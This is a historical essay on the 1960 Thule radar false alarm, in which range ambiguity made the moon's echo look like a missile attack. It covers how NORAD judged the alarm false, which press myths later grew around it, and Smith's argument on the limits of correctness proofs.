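# The 1960 Thule False Alarm: How a Missile-Warning Radar Mistook the Moon for a Soviet Attack

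## The warning system at Thule and what it was built to do

On 5 October 1960, an American radar station at Thule, in north-west Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon and mistakenly warned of a Soviet missile attack. The station had been in service for less than a week. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado Springs, received a level-five alarm, the highest then in use. The system's computer predicted no impacts, and the officers on duty treated the alarm as false.

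Thule was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a radar network for detecting Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. In *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, Thomas Ray traces the plan to June 1955, two years before the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flew. Air defence planners expected Soviet ICBMs in the early 1960s and asked for three northern stations to detect and track them. The estimated cost was $1.3 billion, and the Air Force shelved the proposal.

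In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, so cost became a much weaker objection. The Air Force issued a new requirement on 7 November, when intelligence estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by 1960. According to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon, the Secretary of Defense gave his first approval on 14 January 1958 and wanted Thule working in 1959. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) became the prime contractor. In May 1958 the Secretary approved construction at Thule and at Clear, in Alaska, under a ceiling of $822.7 million that also covered a display centre at NORAD. The third site,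 eventually built at Fylingdales in northern England, had to wait for an agreement with the British government.

### Why the radars faced north, and what 15 minutes would allow

The shortest route from the Soviet Union to the United States crosses the Arctic. American and Canadian planners had already built their bomber defences to face north, and NORAD's *Nineteen Years of Air Defense* (1965) calls this the "polar-orientation" concept. Missiles would take the same route but leave far less time. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1961), in a paper for Senator John Stennis, put the warning time for a bomber attack at two to four hours. Air Force planners estimated that an ICBM's entire flight would take 33 to 46 minutes.

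Defenders could predict where an ICBM would land because it coasts along an arc without turning once its engines stop. A computer could calculate the impact point from a few radar fixes taken early in the flight. The planners expected these predictions to be accurate to within 300 miles, which was too coarse to identify a particular city or air base but enough to show that missiles were heading for North America.

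The 1957 requirement called for an alert to reach NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, at least 15 minutes before impact. In Ray's account, the planners meant to use those minutes chiefly to get aircraft off the ground. Fighters would scatter so that they survived to meet any bombers that followed the missiles, and SAC's own bombers would take off to retaliate. Civilians could also take cover. The planners hoped, too, that Soviet leaders would be less inclined to attack if they expected retaliation.

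Bombers had the most to gain from a warning, because they could escape an attack on their airfield only by taking off. In the early 1960s SAC kept half of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, a figure that Wainstein and colleagues link directly to the warning time from BMEWS. At the peak of a launch, as many as 200 aircraft could take off in one minute. SAC could also launch bombers on a doubtful warning and recall them if it proved wrong, but it could not recall a missile. Even a doubtful warning was therefore useful, as long as commanders used it only to get bombers into the air.

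McNamara explained to Stennis how the fifteen minutes would be used. If the warning was unequivocal, NORAD's commander would declare an Air Defense Emergency, and a telephone conference would connect the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders. The President's order would reach the forces in less than three minutes. That would leave enough time to launch every SAC aircraft on alert, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas D missiles. These figures date from a year after the moon alarm and assume no delay in deciding, although McNamara called the time for decision "the governing factor".

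### From an echo to an alarm

Thule's main instruments were four FPS-50 detection radars. Each had a fixed reflector, a curved wall 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Three transmitter buildings produced the radio energy and sent it through metal ducts to the scanner buildings, where fast switches fed it to rows of horns facing the reflectors. By switching from horn to horn, the radar swept its beam from side to side in a few seconds. Each reflector covered 40 degrees of the horizon, so the four covered an arc of 160 degrees over northern Europe and north central Asia.

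Each FPS-50 projected two of these sweeping beams, or fans, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. Ray gives the range as an estimated 2,500 nautical miles. The beams gained height with distance because the Earth curves away beneath them. By simple geometry, the lower fan was about 200 nautical miles up at a distance of 1,000 nautical miles, and more than 900 up at full range. A missile had to climb a long way before it met the lower fan, and it reached the upper one later still. This is partly why a flight of 33 minutes or more might give only 15 minutes of warning.

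When an object crossed the fans, the radar measured its direction, distance and height above the horizon, and the change between measurements gave its course and speed. A computer called the missile impact predictor then estimated the object's path. In the full design, this estimate went to a second type of radar, the FPS-49 tracker, which had a steerable dish 70 to 80 feet across that could turn through a full circle and tilt from the horizon to straight overhead. The tracker could follow an object, while the detection radars only noted that something had passed through. According to Ray, the tracker was meant to reduce the rate of false alarms and to supply data for working out where real missiles would land.

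The results went to Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs, where NORAD had its combat operations centre in a windowless three-storey building. Another computer there processed and displayed them. The display included the missiles' launch and target areas, the minutes until the next impact, a summary index of the threat over five minutes, the working state of the radar sites, signs of jamming, and the alarm level.

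The system produced alarm levels and impact predictions separately, and on 5 October 1960 NORAD received an alarm level without an impact prediction. An impact prediction was a calculated estimate of where and when a particular object would land. The alarm level graded how serious the detections looked. Ray gives no rule for turning detections into a level, and it is not clear how much of the grading the machine did by itself. He lists NORAD's "alarm level decisions" among the items on the display, which suggests that people had a part in it, but McNamara wrote of an "alarm level generation cycle" that false tracks could set off, which sounds automatic. Perhaps the computer proposed a level and the officers confirmed or changed it. Either way, a high level could appear without an impact prediction. A real attack on North America should have produced both, since a missile heading for a target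 has a point of impact.

The same data were to go at once from Ent to SAC's headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha, and to the Pentagon. The sources disagree about how independent SAC was of NORAD. Wainstein and colleagues report that Air Force headquarters turned down a direct line from the radar sites to SAC, so SAC would have to get its data through NORAD. But McNamara told Stennis that SAC read the warning directly and did not depend on NORAD for it. He may have meant only that SAC had its own screens and did not need to wait for NORAD to declare an emergency, since the same paper describes a NORAD computer that fed the displays at SAC and in Washington.

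### What was missing in October 1960

The spending ceiling of 1958 had reduced the design. Each FPS-50 got two fans instead of the planned three. The original design also gave Thule three trackers, but under an interim plan that the Air Force approved in November 1958, the site would open with its four detection radars and no tracker, and get two trackers later. By the summer of 1960 the need for a tracker had become urgent, and on 4 August the Air Force funded one for Thule. Construction began in October and ended in July 1961, and testing continued until that December. So when the rising moon set off the alarm on 5 October 1960, Thule had no tracking radar to take a second, longer look at whatever had crossed the fans.

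No other BMEWS site could check Thule's reading either. The plan called for three stations with overlapping coverage, but the other two were not yet operating. At Clear, crews were still installing equipment, and the site reached its first capability on 30 June 1961 according to NORAD, or 30 September according to Ray. Work at Fylingdales did not start until late 1960, and the station began operating in September 1963 after 53 strikes and a good deal of bad weather. Thule eventually cost about $425 million, Clear about $350 million and Fylingdales about $120 million. The systems that later backed up BMEWS, some of which detected missiles by quite different means, came into use only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

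Thule itself was open only in a limited sense. NORAD and Wainstein and colleagues date its initial operational capability to 30 September 1960, while Ray gives 1 October, probably because they count from different sides of midnight. Ray writes that the equipment still needed its final calibration and a series of checks and tests after that date. About 700 RCA employees ran and maintained the station, and the Air Defense Command did not take it over until January 1962. Inspectors declared the site manually operable on 31 December 1960 and automatically operable on 30 January 1961 (NORAD gives 31 January for automatic operation). The moon alarm therefore came almost three months before the station was declared fit for even manual operation.

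The line to Colorado was also unfinished, though the records conflict on how much remained to be done. It was designed with two separate routes so that a warning could get through if one failed. One was a submarine cable that ran 1,950 miles from Thule to Newfoundland and joined a commercial microwave network through Canada and the United States. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, and it was not fully working until 15 September 1961. Ray writes in one passage that the cable was in use by September 1960, and in another that it was in place only by December. He also writes that the data links between Thule and the NORAD display were complete in December, by which time technicians had fixed most of the faults in the display's projectors.

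These dates fit together if the cable could carry speech and teletype in September and the equipment for automatic data came later. Ray does not say so, but the route could handle all three. NORAD's description of Clear in the summer of 1961 shows how a station could count as capable without an automatic link. Clear had one working impact-prediction computer instead of the planned two. Staff read its results and sent them by voice or teletype to Colorado Springs, where someone entered them into the display by hand.

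Thule very likely worked in the same way in October 1960. If it did, the alarm of 5 October reached NORAD as a message from one person to another, over a single route. According to NORAD, SAC's display had reached its first capability on the same day as NORAD's, although Wainstein and colleagues write that its installation began only that September. The Pentagon did not yet have a BMEWS display, and NORAD expected one to be ready there on 7 November 1961.

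## How the moon's echo became a missile alarm

A pulse radar measures distance by timing echoes. It sends out a short burst of radio energy, and the delay before an echo returns gives the distance to the object that reflected it. The pulse travels out and back, so the distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light:

R = ct/2

Here R is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres a second) and t is the delay. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles (4,630 kilometres), the estimated limit of Thule's FPS-50 detection radars, took about 31 milliseconds to return. The moon is 384,400 kilometres away on average, so its echo took about 2.6 seconds.

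### Why the moon seemed close

The formula gives the right distance only if the equipment matches each echo to the pulse that caused it. A simple pulse radar times every echo from the latest pulse. That works for nearby objects as long as the radar waits for their echoes before it sends again, which for a range of 2,500 nautical miles means sending no more than about 32 pulses a second. By the time an echo arrives from the moon, dozens more pulses have gone out, and the equipment times it from the wrong one. Engineers call this range ambiguity. The distance that the radar registers is a remainder:

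apparent range = R mod c/(2f)

In this formula, f is the number of pulses per second, and "mod" means the remainder after dividing the first quantity by the second. At 27 pulses a second, for example, a rate sometimes listed for the FPS-50, c/(2f) is about 5,552 kilometres. That length goes into the moon's average distance 69 times, with about 1,330 kilometres left over. The echo would arrive after 69 further pulses had left and would look like the echo of something about 1,330 kilometres from Thule.

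This calculation does not give the distance the radar registered on 5 October 1960, because a small change in the pulse rate changes the result greatly. At 27.1 pulses a second, the moon would appear about 2,750 kilometres away. But at either rate, more than four-fifths of the possible remainders fall within the radar's 4,630-kilometre range, so the moon was likely to appear in the region where missiles were expected. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, who ran the project for RCA, describes the same effect without the arithmetic, saying that the moon's reflections looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles.

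### Why the echo was so strong

Radars don't normally make this kind of mistake, because echoes weaken rapidly with distance. The pulse spreads out on its way to the object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the returning power is proportional to σ/R⁴. Here R is the distance to the object and σ is its radar cross-section, an area that expresses how large it appears to a radar. The moon is about 77 times as far away as a target at 5,000 kilometres, so distance alone should make its echo about 35 million times weaker.

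The moon's size more than makes up for this. Lincoln Laboratory's *Radar Studies of the Moon* (1967) put the moon's radar cross-section at 0.065 ± 0.008 of the area of its disc. The researchers measured this at a wavelength of 23 centimetres, after calibrating their radar on a metal sphere in orbit, and used the same fraction for data at 68 centimetres, close to the BMEWS wavelength of about 70. *Lunar Radar Scattering at 6 and 12 Meter Wavelengths* (Burns, 1968) found the published values nearly constant except at the longest wavelengths, where the measurements were poor.

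The moon's disc covers about 9.5 × 10¹² square metres, so its cross-section is about 6.2 × 10¹¹ square metres. Compared with a target of one square metre at 5,000 kilometres, its echo is stronger by a factor of

(6.2 × 10¹¹) × (5,000/384,400)⁴ ≈ 18,000

This rough estimate ignores the shape of the beam and the length of the pulse. A missile's empty fuel tank might have a cross-section well above one square metre, but even if the cross-section were 100 square metres, the moon's echo would be more than 170 times stronger.

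Although the moon is about 2,000 miles wide, most of the radar energy it reflects comes from a small area at the centre of the disc, the part nearest the Earth. *A Theory of Radar Scattering by the Moon* (Senior and Siegel, 1960) cites measurements in which half the power came from a circle 105 miles in radius, about a tenth of the moon's radius. The moon therefore appears much more compact to a radar than to the eye, which makes its echo easier to mistake for a missile's.

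Six months after the alarm, the Pentagon's directorate of research and engineering (ODDR&E) described echoes from the moon as a "nuisance" that engineers had to screen out. Only a few years earlier, according to its *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), such an echo had been a remarkable achievement.

### How the moon differed from a missile

Range ambiguity corrupted only the distance measurement, and the moon's other measurements were quite unlike a missile's. An ICBM coasts at several kilometres a second, while the moon's distance from Thule changes by less than 200 metres a second, mostly because the Earth's rotation carries the station towards the rising moon. Motion towards a radar raises the frequency of the echo (the Doppler shift) by 2v/λ, where v is the speed of approach and λ the wavelength. At a wavelength of 70 centimetres, an object approaching at five kilometres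 a second shifts the echo by about 14,000 hertz, while the moon shifts it by less than 600.

The moon and a missile should also have taken very different times to pass from the lower fan to the upper one, 3.5 degrees higher. At a distance of 1,000 nautical miles, the upper fan was roughly 100 kilometres above the lower, so a missile climbing at three kilometres a second would cross the gap in well under a minute. The moon would take much longer because it rises only as fast as the Earth turns.

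Ray reports that the alarm came first from the lower fan and then, after 20 minutes, from the upper. This is far too slow for a missile, but it is also too fast for the moon. Allowing for its own motion, the moon moves around the sky at about 14.5 degrees an hour. How much of that motion is upward depends on latitude, and very little of it is upward near the pole. FortWiki's *BMEWS System* places the Thule radars at 76.6 degrees north, which fits Ray's figure of 927 miles from the pole. The fastest possible climb there is

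14.5° × cos 76.6° ≈ 3.4° an hour

At that rate the moon needs about an hour to rise the 3.5 degrees between the fans. In 20 minutes it would rise little more than one degree. The interval depends partly on which edges one measures from, because the fans had some thickness and the moon is half a degree wide, but Ray does not explain how he arrived at 20 minutes. Wainstein and colleagues do not mention an interval, and they write that the echoes appeared in "one of the Thule fans", whereas Ray describes two. Both official studies agree that the moon caused the alarm, but the order and timing of the detections remain uncertain.

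### Why the computer predicted no impacts

The moon's echo gave the impact-prediction computer a real direction, a false distance and almost no speed. A real object 1,330 kilometres from Thule and moving that slowly would have fallen almost straight down into the Arctic, so those numbers could not have come from a missile on its way to the United States.

An alarm seems to have required less evidence than an impact prediction. Ray describes later false reports that came from one fan alone, so the system could register a threat without the second set of measurements that would show where an object was going. The number of echoes may also have mattered. In his memoir *BMEWS* (1996), Gene McManus, a technician who worked on Thule's tracking radar, writes that the angles, speeds and Doppler shifts did not match the computer's model of a real threat, but the moon produced so many returns that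 they overwhelmed the computer, which sent out thousands of warnings.

A rough calculation supports the claim about the number of echoes. If the lower fan was about one degree thick, the moon would have taken about 25 minutes to pass through it. The beam swept across every few seconds, so the radar could have collected hundreds of echoes. A missile would have crossed the fan in seconds and produced only a few.

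McManus is less reliable on the alarm itself. He calls himself one of the newly arrived tracker technicians, and Thule's tracker was not finished until July 1961, so he probably heard about the alarm from others. He also says the warnings went to Cheyenne Mountain, but NORAD was still working from Ent Air Force Base in 1960. The station very likely reported to Colorado by voice or teletype, which is hard to reconcile with the "thousands" of warnings he describes, unless he means signals inside the computer. His description of a flood of echoes is plausible, but no official account confirms that the flood caused the level five alarm.

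### Had nobody thought of the moon?

Some popular accounts blame the alarm on a simple oversight. Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* reports that the designers had not thought of the moon. McManus is slightly more cautious, writing that they had "apparently" not considered that their beams would reach it and return.

Radar engineers knew that the moon reflected radar. The US Army's Signal Corps had detected its echo in 1946, and much had been published on the subject by the time BMEWS opened. Senior and Siegel published their theory in the May–June 1960 issue of a national radio journal, a few months before the alarm. They review more than a decade of experiments, including some in which engineers relayed Morse code and speech by bouncing signals off the moon. Their data include Canadian recordings made at 488 megahertz, not far above the 404 to 446 megahertz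 that BMEWS used. They also mention that the radar at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts was sensitive enough to detect the faint echo from the moon's outer edge. That radar belonged to Lincoln Laboratory, which had also helped to design BMEWS.

BMEWS also had its own test radar in Trinidad. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS)* dates the radar's first operation to 4 February 1959 and lists missiles, satellites and meteors among the objects it observed. Engineers there reportedly tested reflections from the moon in early 1960, but the page does not mention this, and the case for prior knowledge does not depend on it.

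It is harder to show that anyone applied this knowledge to the warning system. Ray's summary of the Air Force's November 1957 requirement says that the system had to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but does not mention the moon. The Air Force was evidently thinking about natural objects that might look like missiles, and may have assumed that the moon was outside the radar's range. In the ordinary sense it was, since the FPS-50's range was less than one-eightieth of the distance to the moon.

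So the popular claim is too broad. Lunar echoes were well known, and people close to the project had studied them, but the station had no working means of rejecting them when it opened. None of these sources records whether the designers overlooked the problem, underestimated it or planned to deal with it in later tests.

### The repair

Ignoring late echoes would not have worked, because the equipment could not tell that the moon's echo was late. It arrived in the same short interval after a later pulse as a missile's echo would. The engineers needed a way to tell echoes of old pulses from echoes of new ones.

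The official histories say little about how the problem was solved. Wainstein and colleagues mention "improved gating procedures", which filter out echoes that meet a set condition. Ray describes a permanent "fix" that stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Time gives the credit to Holmes, who reportedly recognised the moon from a description over the telephone.

McManus describes a device that the technicians called the Moon Gater, which RCA engineers designed and fitted to all the BMEWS receivers. The staff switched it on when the moon was forecast to rise in an area the radars covered, and it changed the receivers' frequency every second and a half. A missile's echo returned within 31 milliseconds, almost always before the next change, but the moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, so the receiver had moved to another frequency by the time it arrived.

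His description leaves out two things the method would need. The transmitter would have to change frequency along with the receiver, or the receiver would miss the missiles too. There would also have to be at least three frequencies. With only two, the receiver would return to the original frequency 1.5 seconds after the first change and stay on it for another 1.5 seconds, and about 70 per cent of the moon's echoes would arrive in that period. With three in rotation, the receiver would always be on a different frequency when the moon's echo arrived. Only the missile echoes of pulses sent in the last 31 milliseconds before a change, about one in fifty, could be lost.

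McManus is a more reliable source on the device than on the alarm, because he worked at the station while the device was in use. He remembers that the changes left the receivers slightly out of tune, and that lights in the monitoring room regularly turned from green to yellow, the colour for a marginal component. His account fits Ray's, because a filter in the receiver would stop the moon's echoes before they reached the computer. The two men were probably describing the same repair, although Ray does not give enough detail to be sure.

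### The next false alarms

The next false alarms came soon afterward and originated at the station itself. Ray reports that electrical interference produced spurious detections in a single fan. Investigators traced the interference to vehicles driving near the radar reflectors and to the signal generators technicians used to service the receivers. The station fitted suppression kits to vehicles allowed near the reflectors and restricted the generators to closed, screened rooms.

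In April 1961 ODDR&E was still reporting problems with Thule's data, "particularly with regard to false alarm rates". Its staff considered these normal for a complex new system and expected the engineers to solve them. They also expected the tracking radar, then under construction, to help.

By 1961, enough satellites and fragments of satellites and rockets were in orbit to set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at Clear. They resembled missiles more closely than the moon had. A satellite in low orbit is actually within the radar's range, travels at seven or eight kilometres a second and can pass through both fans quickly. Its speed and Doppler shift may not distinguish it from a missile, and the Moon Gater would let its echoes through. Its path is different because it continues around the Earth instead of coming down.

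The designers had plenty of experience with satellites, because the test radar in Trinidad had been observing them since 1959. They still had to modify the system after it went into service. In July 1961 engineers installed a change at Thule and Clear that, according to Ray, kept satellite data from generating false alarms.

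## How NORAD judged the alarm false, and how the story grew

The officers on duty on 5 October 1960 decided the alarm was false before anyone had traced it to the moon. According to Ray, one reason was that the level-five alarm came without impact predictions. Wainstein and colleagues also mention the missing predictions. They add that SAC treated the alarm as false too, and that a later investigation identified the moon as the cause.

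Both accounts are only a few sentences long. They name no officers, do not say how long the decision took, and mention no telephone calls, bombers or broken cables. The absence of a telephone call means little, because a short summary would probably leave one out anyway. But Wainstein and colleagues were writing a classified history of how the United States commanded its nuclear forces, and they would hardly have omitted a worldwide alert of those forces if they had known of one.

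If Ray's doubtful figure of 20 minutes between the two fans is right, the alarm also became less believable as it went on. BMEWS was supposed to give 15 to 37 minutes of warning, so the first missiles of a real attack could have landed before the second report.

### The first press reports

The public learned of the alarm seven weeks later. The National Guardian (1960), a left-wing New York weekly, reported on 19 December that the story had first appeared in London on 24 November and that SAC had confirmed it almost two weeks later. The paper did not say which parts SAC had confirmed.

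In this version, Thule's screens filled with "specks and blobs", which a computer interpreted as a mass missile attack. SAC received a warning by red telephone and was told it was unconfirmed, and 1,500 bombers around the world stood by. SAC asked Thule for confirmation but got no answer. The officers at Thule had quickly realised their mistake, but an iceberg had cut the submarine cable, and they needed half an hour to find a radio that could relay the all-clear.

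The article contains several mistakes. It dates the alarm to November and assigns Thule's radar to the Distant Early Warning Line, an older chain built to detect bombers. It has the bombers standing by for 30 minutes in one paragraph and for "more than five minutes" in another. Its figure of 1,500 ready bombers is also doubtful. In *4-Minute Nightmare*, a report for the Washington Star, Richard Fryklund (1962) writes that SAC under President Eisenhower was still working towards having a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert. Even at that rate, 1,500 ready bombers would have required a fleet of 4,500, far more than SAC had.

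The broken cable is somewhat plausible. Thule's second route to Colorado was not yet fully working, so a break would have left the station with only its emergency equipment. Ray reports that fishing trawlers cut BMEWS cables at around this time. But he mentions no iceberg and no break during the alarm, and the iceberg would have had to strike in the short interval between the warning and the correction. If the report from the upper fan reached NORAD 20 minutes after the first, the line was still working then. The newspapers may have combined the alarm with a cable failure from another day, though no source shows this.

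The story caused some alarm in Britain. According to the National Guardian, the Daily Mail asked US Air Force officers whether they had orders to fire on the basis of a single radar report. One replied that they might launch before any bombs fell on America if "all our sources" confirmed an attack. Michael Frayn, writing in the Manchester Guardian, guessed that "incredulity and funk" had held the Pentagon back.

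### Slemon and the Khrushchev question

In the best-known part of the story, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, asks where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is. This detail was in print by November 1961, when Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, reprinted an article from The Nation by Roger Hagan, a teaching fellow at Harvard. Hagan wrote that Slemon was in charge of NORAD that day and that an officer told him Khrushchev was in New York. A Soviet attack seemed inconceivable while Khrushchev was there, and Hagan called this "one reason" why the United States did not retaliate.

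Hagan did not say where he had heard this. His source may have been John Hubbell, who also wrote about the alarm in 1961, for Reader's Digest. Hagan was arguing against fallout shelters, and the anecdote helped his case. He reasoned that the same radar data would have looked more like an attack if Khrushchev had been working from a blast shelter. Still, the story fits the circumstances. Khrushchev was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and Slemon would naturally have taken charge if NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, was away.

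A modern retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, describes the scene in more detail. Colonel Robert Gould, on duty in the operations centre, cannot reach Kuter, who is on an aircraft. He telephones Slemon at North Bay, in Ontario, and Brigadier General Harris Hull, NORAD's chief of intelligence, joins the call and answers the question about Khrushchev. Nothing in the official histories contradicts these calls, but other parts of the retelling are wrong or doubtful:

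- Slemon finds it odd that the stations at Clear and Fylingdales have not confirmed the attack. Neither was operating yet.
- The level-five alarm gives him the authority to order a nuclear strike. In McNamara's account, that order came from the President.
- He compares the number of missiles on the display with a known Soviet arsenal of four. That looks like hindsight, since American intelligence had projected a far larger force for 1960.

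The missing impact predictions are the only reason for doubt that appears in the official histories, and only Ray states outright that they decided the matter. A television re-creation on the American network CBS supports him. According to Time's review of the programme, which seems to date from 1961, the computers showed neither a launch point nor any impact points, and NORAD's commander concluded that there was no attack. CBS broadcast the programme before Ray finished his classified study, so its makers probably got this detail from NORAD.

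Early but second-hand accounts support the story of the Khrushchev question. The question may well have strengthened a judgement the officers were already forming. They would also have had good reason to distrust a station that had opened less than a week earlier, though no early account gives this as a reason for their decision.

The argument that there were too many missiles is the hardest to assess, because the sources disagree about how many the system reported. The CBS programme showed more than a hundred objects, while Fryklund wrote of a single ICBM. Gene McManus's memoir *BMEWS* describes thousands of warnings. Among modern versions, Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles and Today I Found Out reports nearly 1,000. The writers may have been counting different things, since the moon alone could produce hundreds of separate echoes. The official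 histories give no number.

### Did the bombers move?

In December 1960, the National Guardian reported that the bombers were standing by, but within a year another account had them taking off. Bertrand Russell (1961) wrote in *Has Man a Future?* that radar operators had mistaken flights of wild birds, and at least once the moon, for Soviet missiles. He said the bombers "started on their way" and turned back only when someone discovered the mistake. He gave no source for this, and used it to argue for nuclear disarmament.

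Time's profile of Brainerd Holmes, apparently from August 1962, describes the bombers as "poised on the runways". That happened during a different false alarm, which SAC and the Pentagon had kept secret for months before Fryklund revealed it on 1 April 1962.

At five one morning in late autumn 1961, at the height of the crisis over Berlin, lights on a board at SAC headquarters indicated that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. The officers knew that a Soviet attack might begin with the destruction of the radar stations. They tried to call Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all bombers on alert to taxi to the runways and prepare to take off. Communications returned after about four minutes, and both the radars and Colorado Springs were unharmed. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and half its force was ready for take-off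 12½ minutes after Power's order. The back-up lines should have been independent, but they all ran through one point, where the fault had occurred.

The mentions of bombers in the moon story cannot all have come from this episode, because the National Guardian described bombers standing by a year before it happened, but the detail about runways could have. Time's profile seems to have appeared four months after Fryklund's report, and its writer may have confused the two alarms, but this is conjecture.

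The profile is also unreliable about the time of day. In it, the alarm comes at night and a telephone call gets Holmes out of bed in New Jersey. The moon was about a day past full, and a nearly full moon rises around sunset, which at Thule in early October is about five in the afternoon. The moon would have needed roughly another hour to reach the lower fan. By then it was mid-afternoon in Colorado and early evening in New Jersey, when Holmes was unlikely to be in bed.

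SAC probably reacted in some way. It confirmed at least part of the press story, and Fryklund writes that it "responded quickly" to the moon alarm. But he presents the runway alert of 1961 as something new and mentions no bombers moving in 1960. Crews on ground alert were already waiting to take off at short notice, so an order to stand by might have changed little. Most likely, SAC warned some crews and the bombers stayed where they were.

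### Other popular claims

Later writers added details. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology, quotes Marc Ian Barasch's *The Little Black Book of Atomic War*. In Barasch's account, aircraft scramble, crews fuel missiles and an officer recalls that "Fingers were definitely placed on buttons". Barasch correctly sets the alarm in the afternoon, but he calls the radar White Alice, the name of a communications network in Alaska.

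In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Wright (2015) writes that the warning came with 99.9 per cent certainty. He notes that some accounts describe calm officers and others a sense of panic. Online retellings have added an order for DEFCON 1, the highest state of readiness for American forces, and someone at Thule who looked out of the window and saw the moon.

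| Claim | Earliest source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The computer was 99.9 per cent certain | Unclear; Wright repeats it without a source | The official histories give an alarm level but no percentage |
| A thousand missiles appeared | Unclear; perhaps the "thousands" of warnings in *BMEWS* (1996) | No official count; press figures from the early 1960s include one and "more than a hundred" |
| The United States went to DEFCON 1 | Recent online retellings | No support in the official histories; perhaps a confusion with the highest alarm level |
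| Bombers waited on the runways | Time's profile of Holmes | SAC treated the alarm as false, though it may have told crews to stand by |
| An iceberg cut the cable | National Guardian | Possible but unconfirmed; Ray mentions only cuts by trawlers |
| Someone looked out of the window | Recent online retellings | Doubtful; in the National Guardian's account, clouds hid the moon |
| Cheyenne Mountain shut its doors for hours | *BMEWS* | False; NORAD was still at Ent Air Force Base, and NORAD's own summary for early 1961 lists its hardened centre as a future project |

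### How close did it come to war?

A nuclear launch would have required several more steps, and no reliable source reports that anyone took them. NORAD would first have had to accept the alarm as real. SAC could then have launched its bombers, which were then by far the largest part of the American nuclear force. Fryklund explains that the crews would still have turned back unless they received a second order, and that commanders would have had at least two hours to look for other signs of an attack before the President decided. Even in the CBS re-creation, the officers only considered advising Washington to retaliate.

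A later false alarm set off a much larger response. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live displays, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would have commanded a nuclear war. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was reportedly a minute away from telephoning President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. By contrast, the Archive describes the moon alarm as one that people "quickly understood to be false".

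The moon alarm was more dangerous in one respect, because the officers had so little to check it against. In 1979 and 1980, other warning sensors showed no attack, which helped commanders call off their response. In 1960 there was no second BMEWS station to consult. If the cable really did break, SAC received an attack warning from Thule and then lost contact with it, as it would have if Thule had been destroyed. A year later, SAC sent its bombers to the runways because of a loss of contact alone.

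The political situation could also have changed how the officers read the same data. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse at a time of serious tension, when nervous officials might have launched bombers or done something more drastic. Wright applies similar reasoning to future false alarms. The 1961 alert lends this argument some support. Power moved his bombers during the Berlin crisis although no radar had reported a missile, but he kept them on the ground.

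Launching the bombers would have been risky even though SAC could recall them. Hagan warned in 1961 that an ambiguous signal on Soviet radar screens might lead the Soviet Union to attack, and hundreds of American bombers taking off at once could have produced such a signal. There is no good evidence that any bombers took off on 5 October 1960. The alarm would probably have come close to causing a war only if the officers had already been expecting an attack, or if the echoes had moved enough like missiles for the computer to predict where they would land.

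## What the case shows about relying on computers and AI

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with the moon alarm. Smith, a researcher at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a Budapest symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The US Defense Department had spent ten years and many millions of dollars on program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program is correct. Some people had also proposed systems in which computers would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the moon alarm and that such proofs could not make automatic launching safe.

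### Why a proof would not have found the moon

Smith begins by explaining that a program's designer first forms a model of the problem, a simplified description that keeps some features of the world and drops the rest. Designers of traffic lights, for example, may treat a vehicle as a quantity of metal passing over a detector, so a bicycle, which contains too little metal, doesn't trigger the lights. Every model must leave things out to be usable, but the program acts in the real world, where the omitted things still exist.

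A proof of correctness also needs a specification, which states what the program must achieve without saying how. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B. The specification might read:

Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C

Suppose a programmer proves that a program meets this specification, then enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. Since 1 × 14 = 14, the answer meets the specification and the proof is sound. The programmer wanted factors other than 1 and C but forgot to say so. Ruling out 1 is not enough, because −1 × −14 is also 14. If the programmer also rules out −1, a prime number such as 13 has no permitted answer, and the specification needs another clause.

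A correctness proof compares two descriptions, the program and its specification, that people have written in terms of the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He thought the exercise useful because writing an exact specification often exposes mistakes. But a proof cannot reveal something that is missing from both descriptions. Smith wrote that logicians had a precise theory of how a program relates to its model but no theory of how the model relates to the world. If the designers' model of the sky contained missiles and meteors but no moon, a program could meet its specification and still raise a false alarm.

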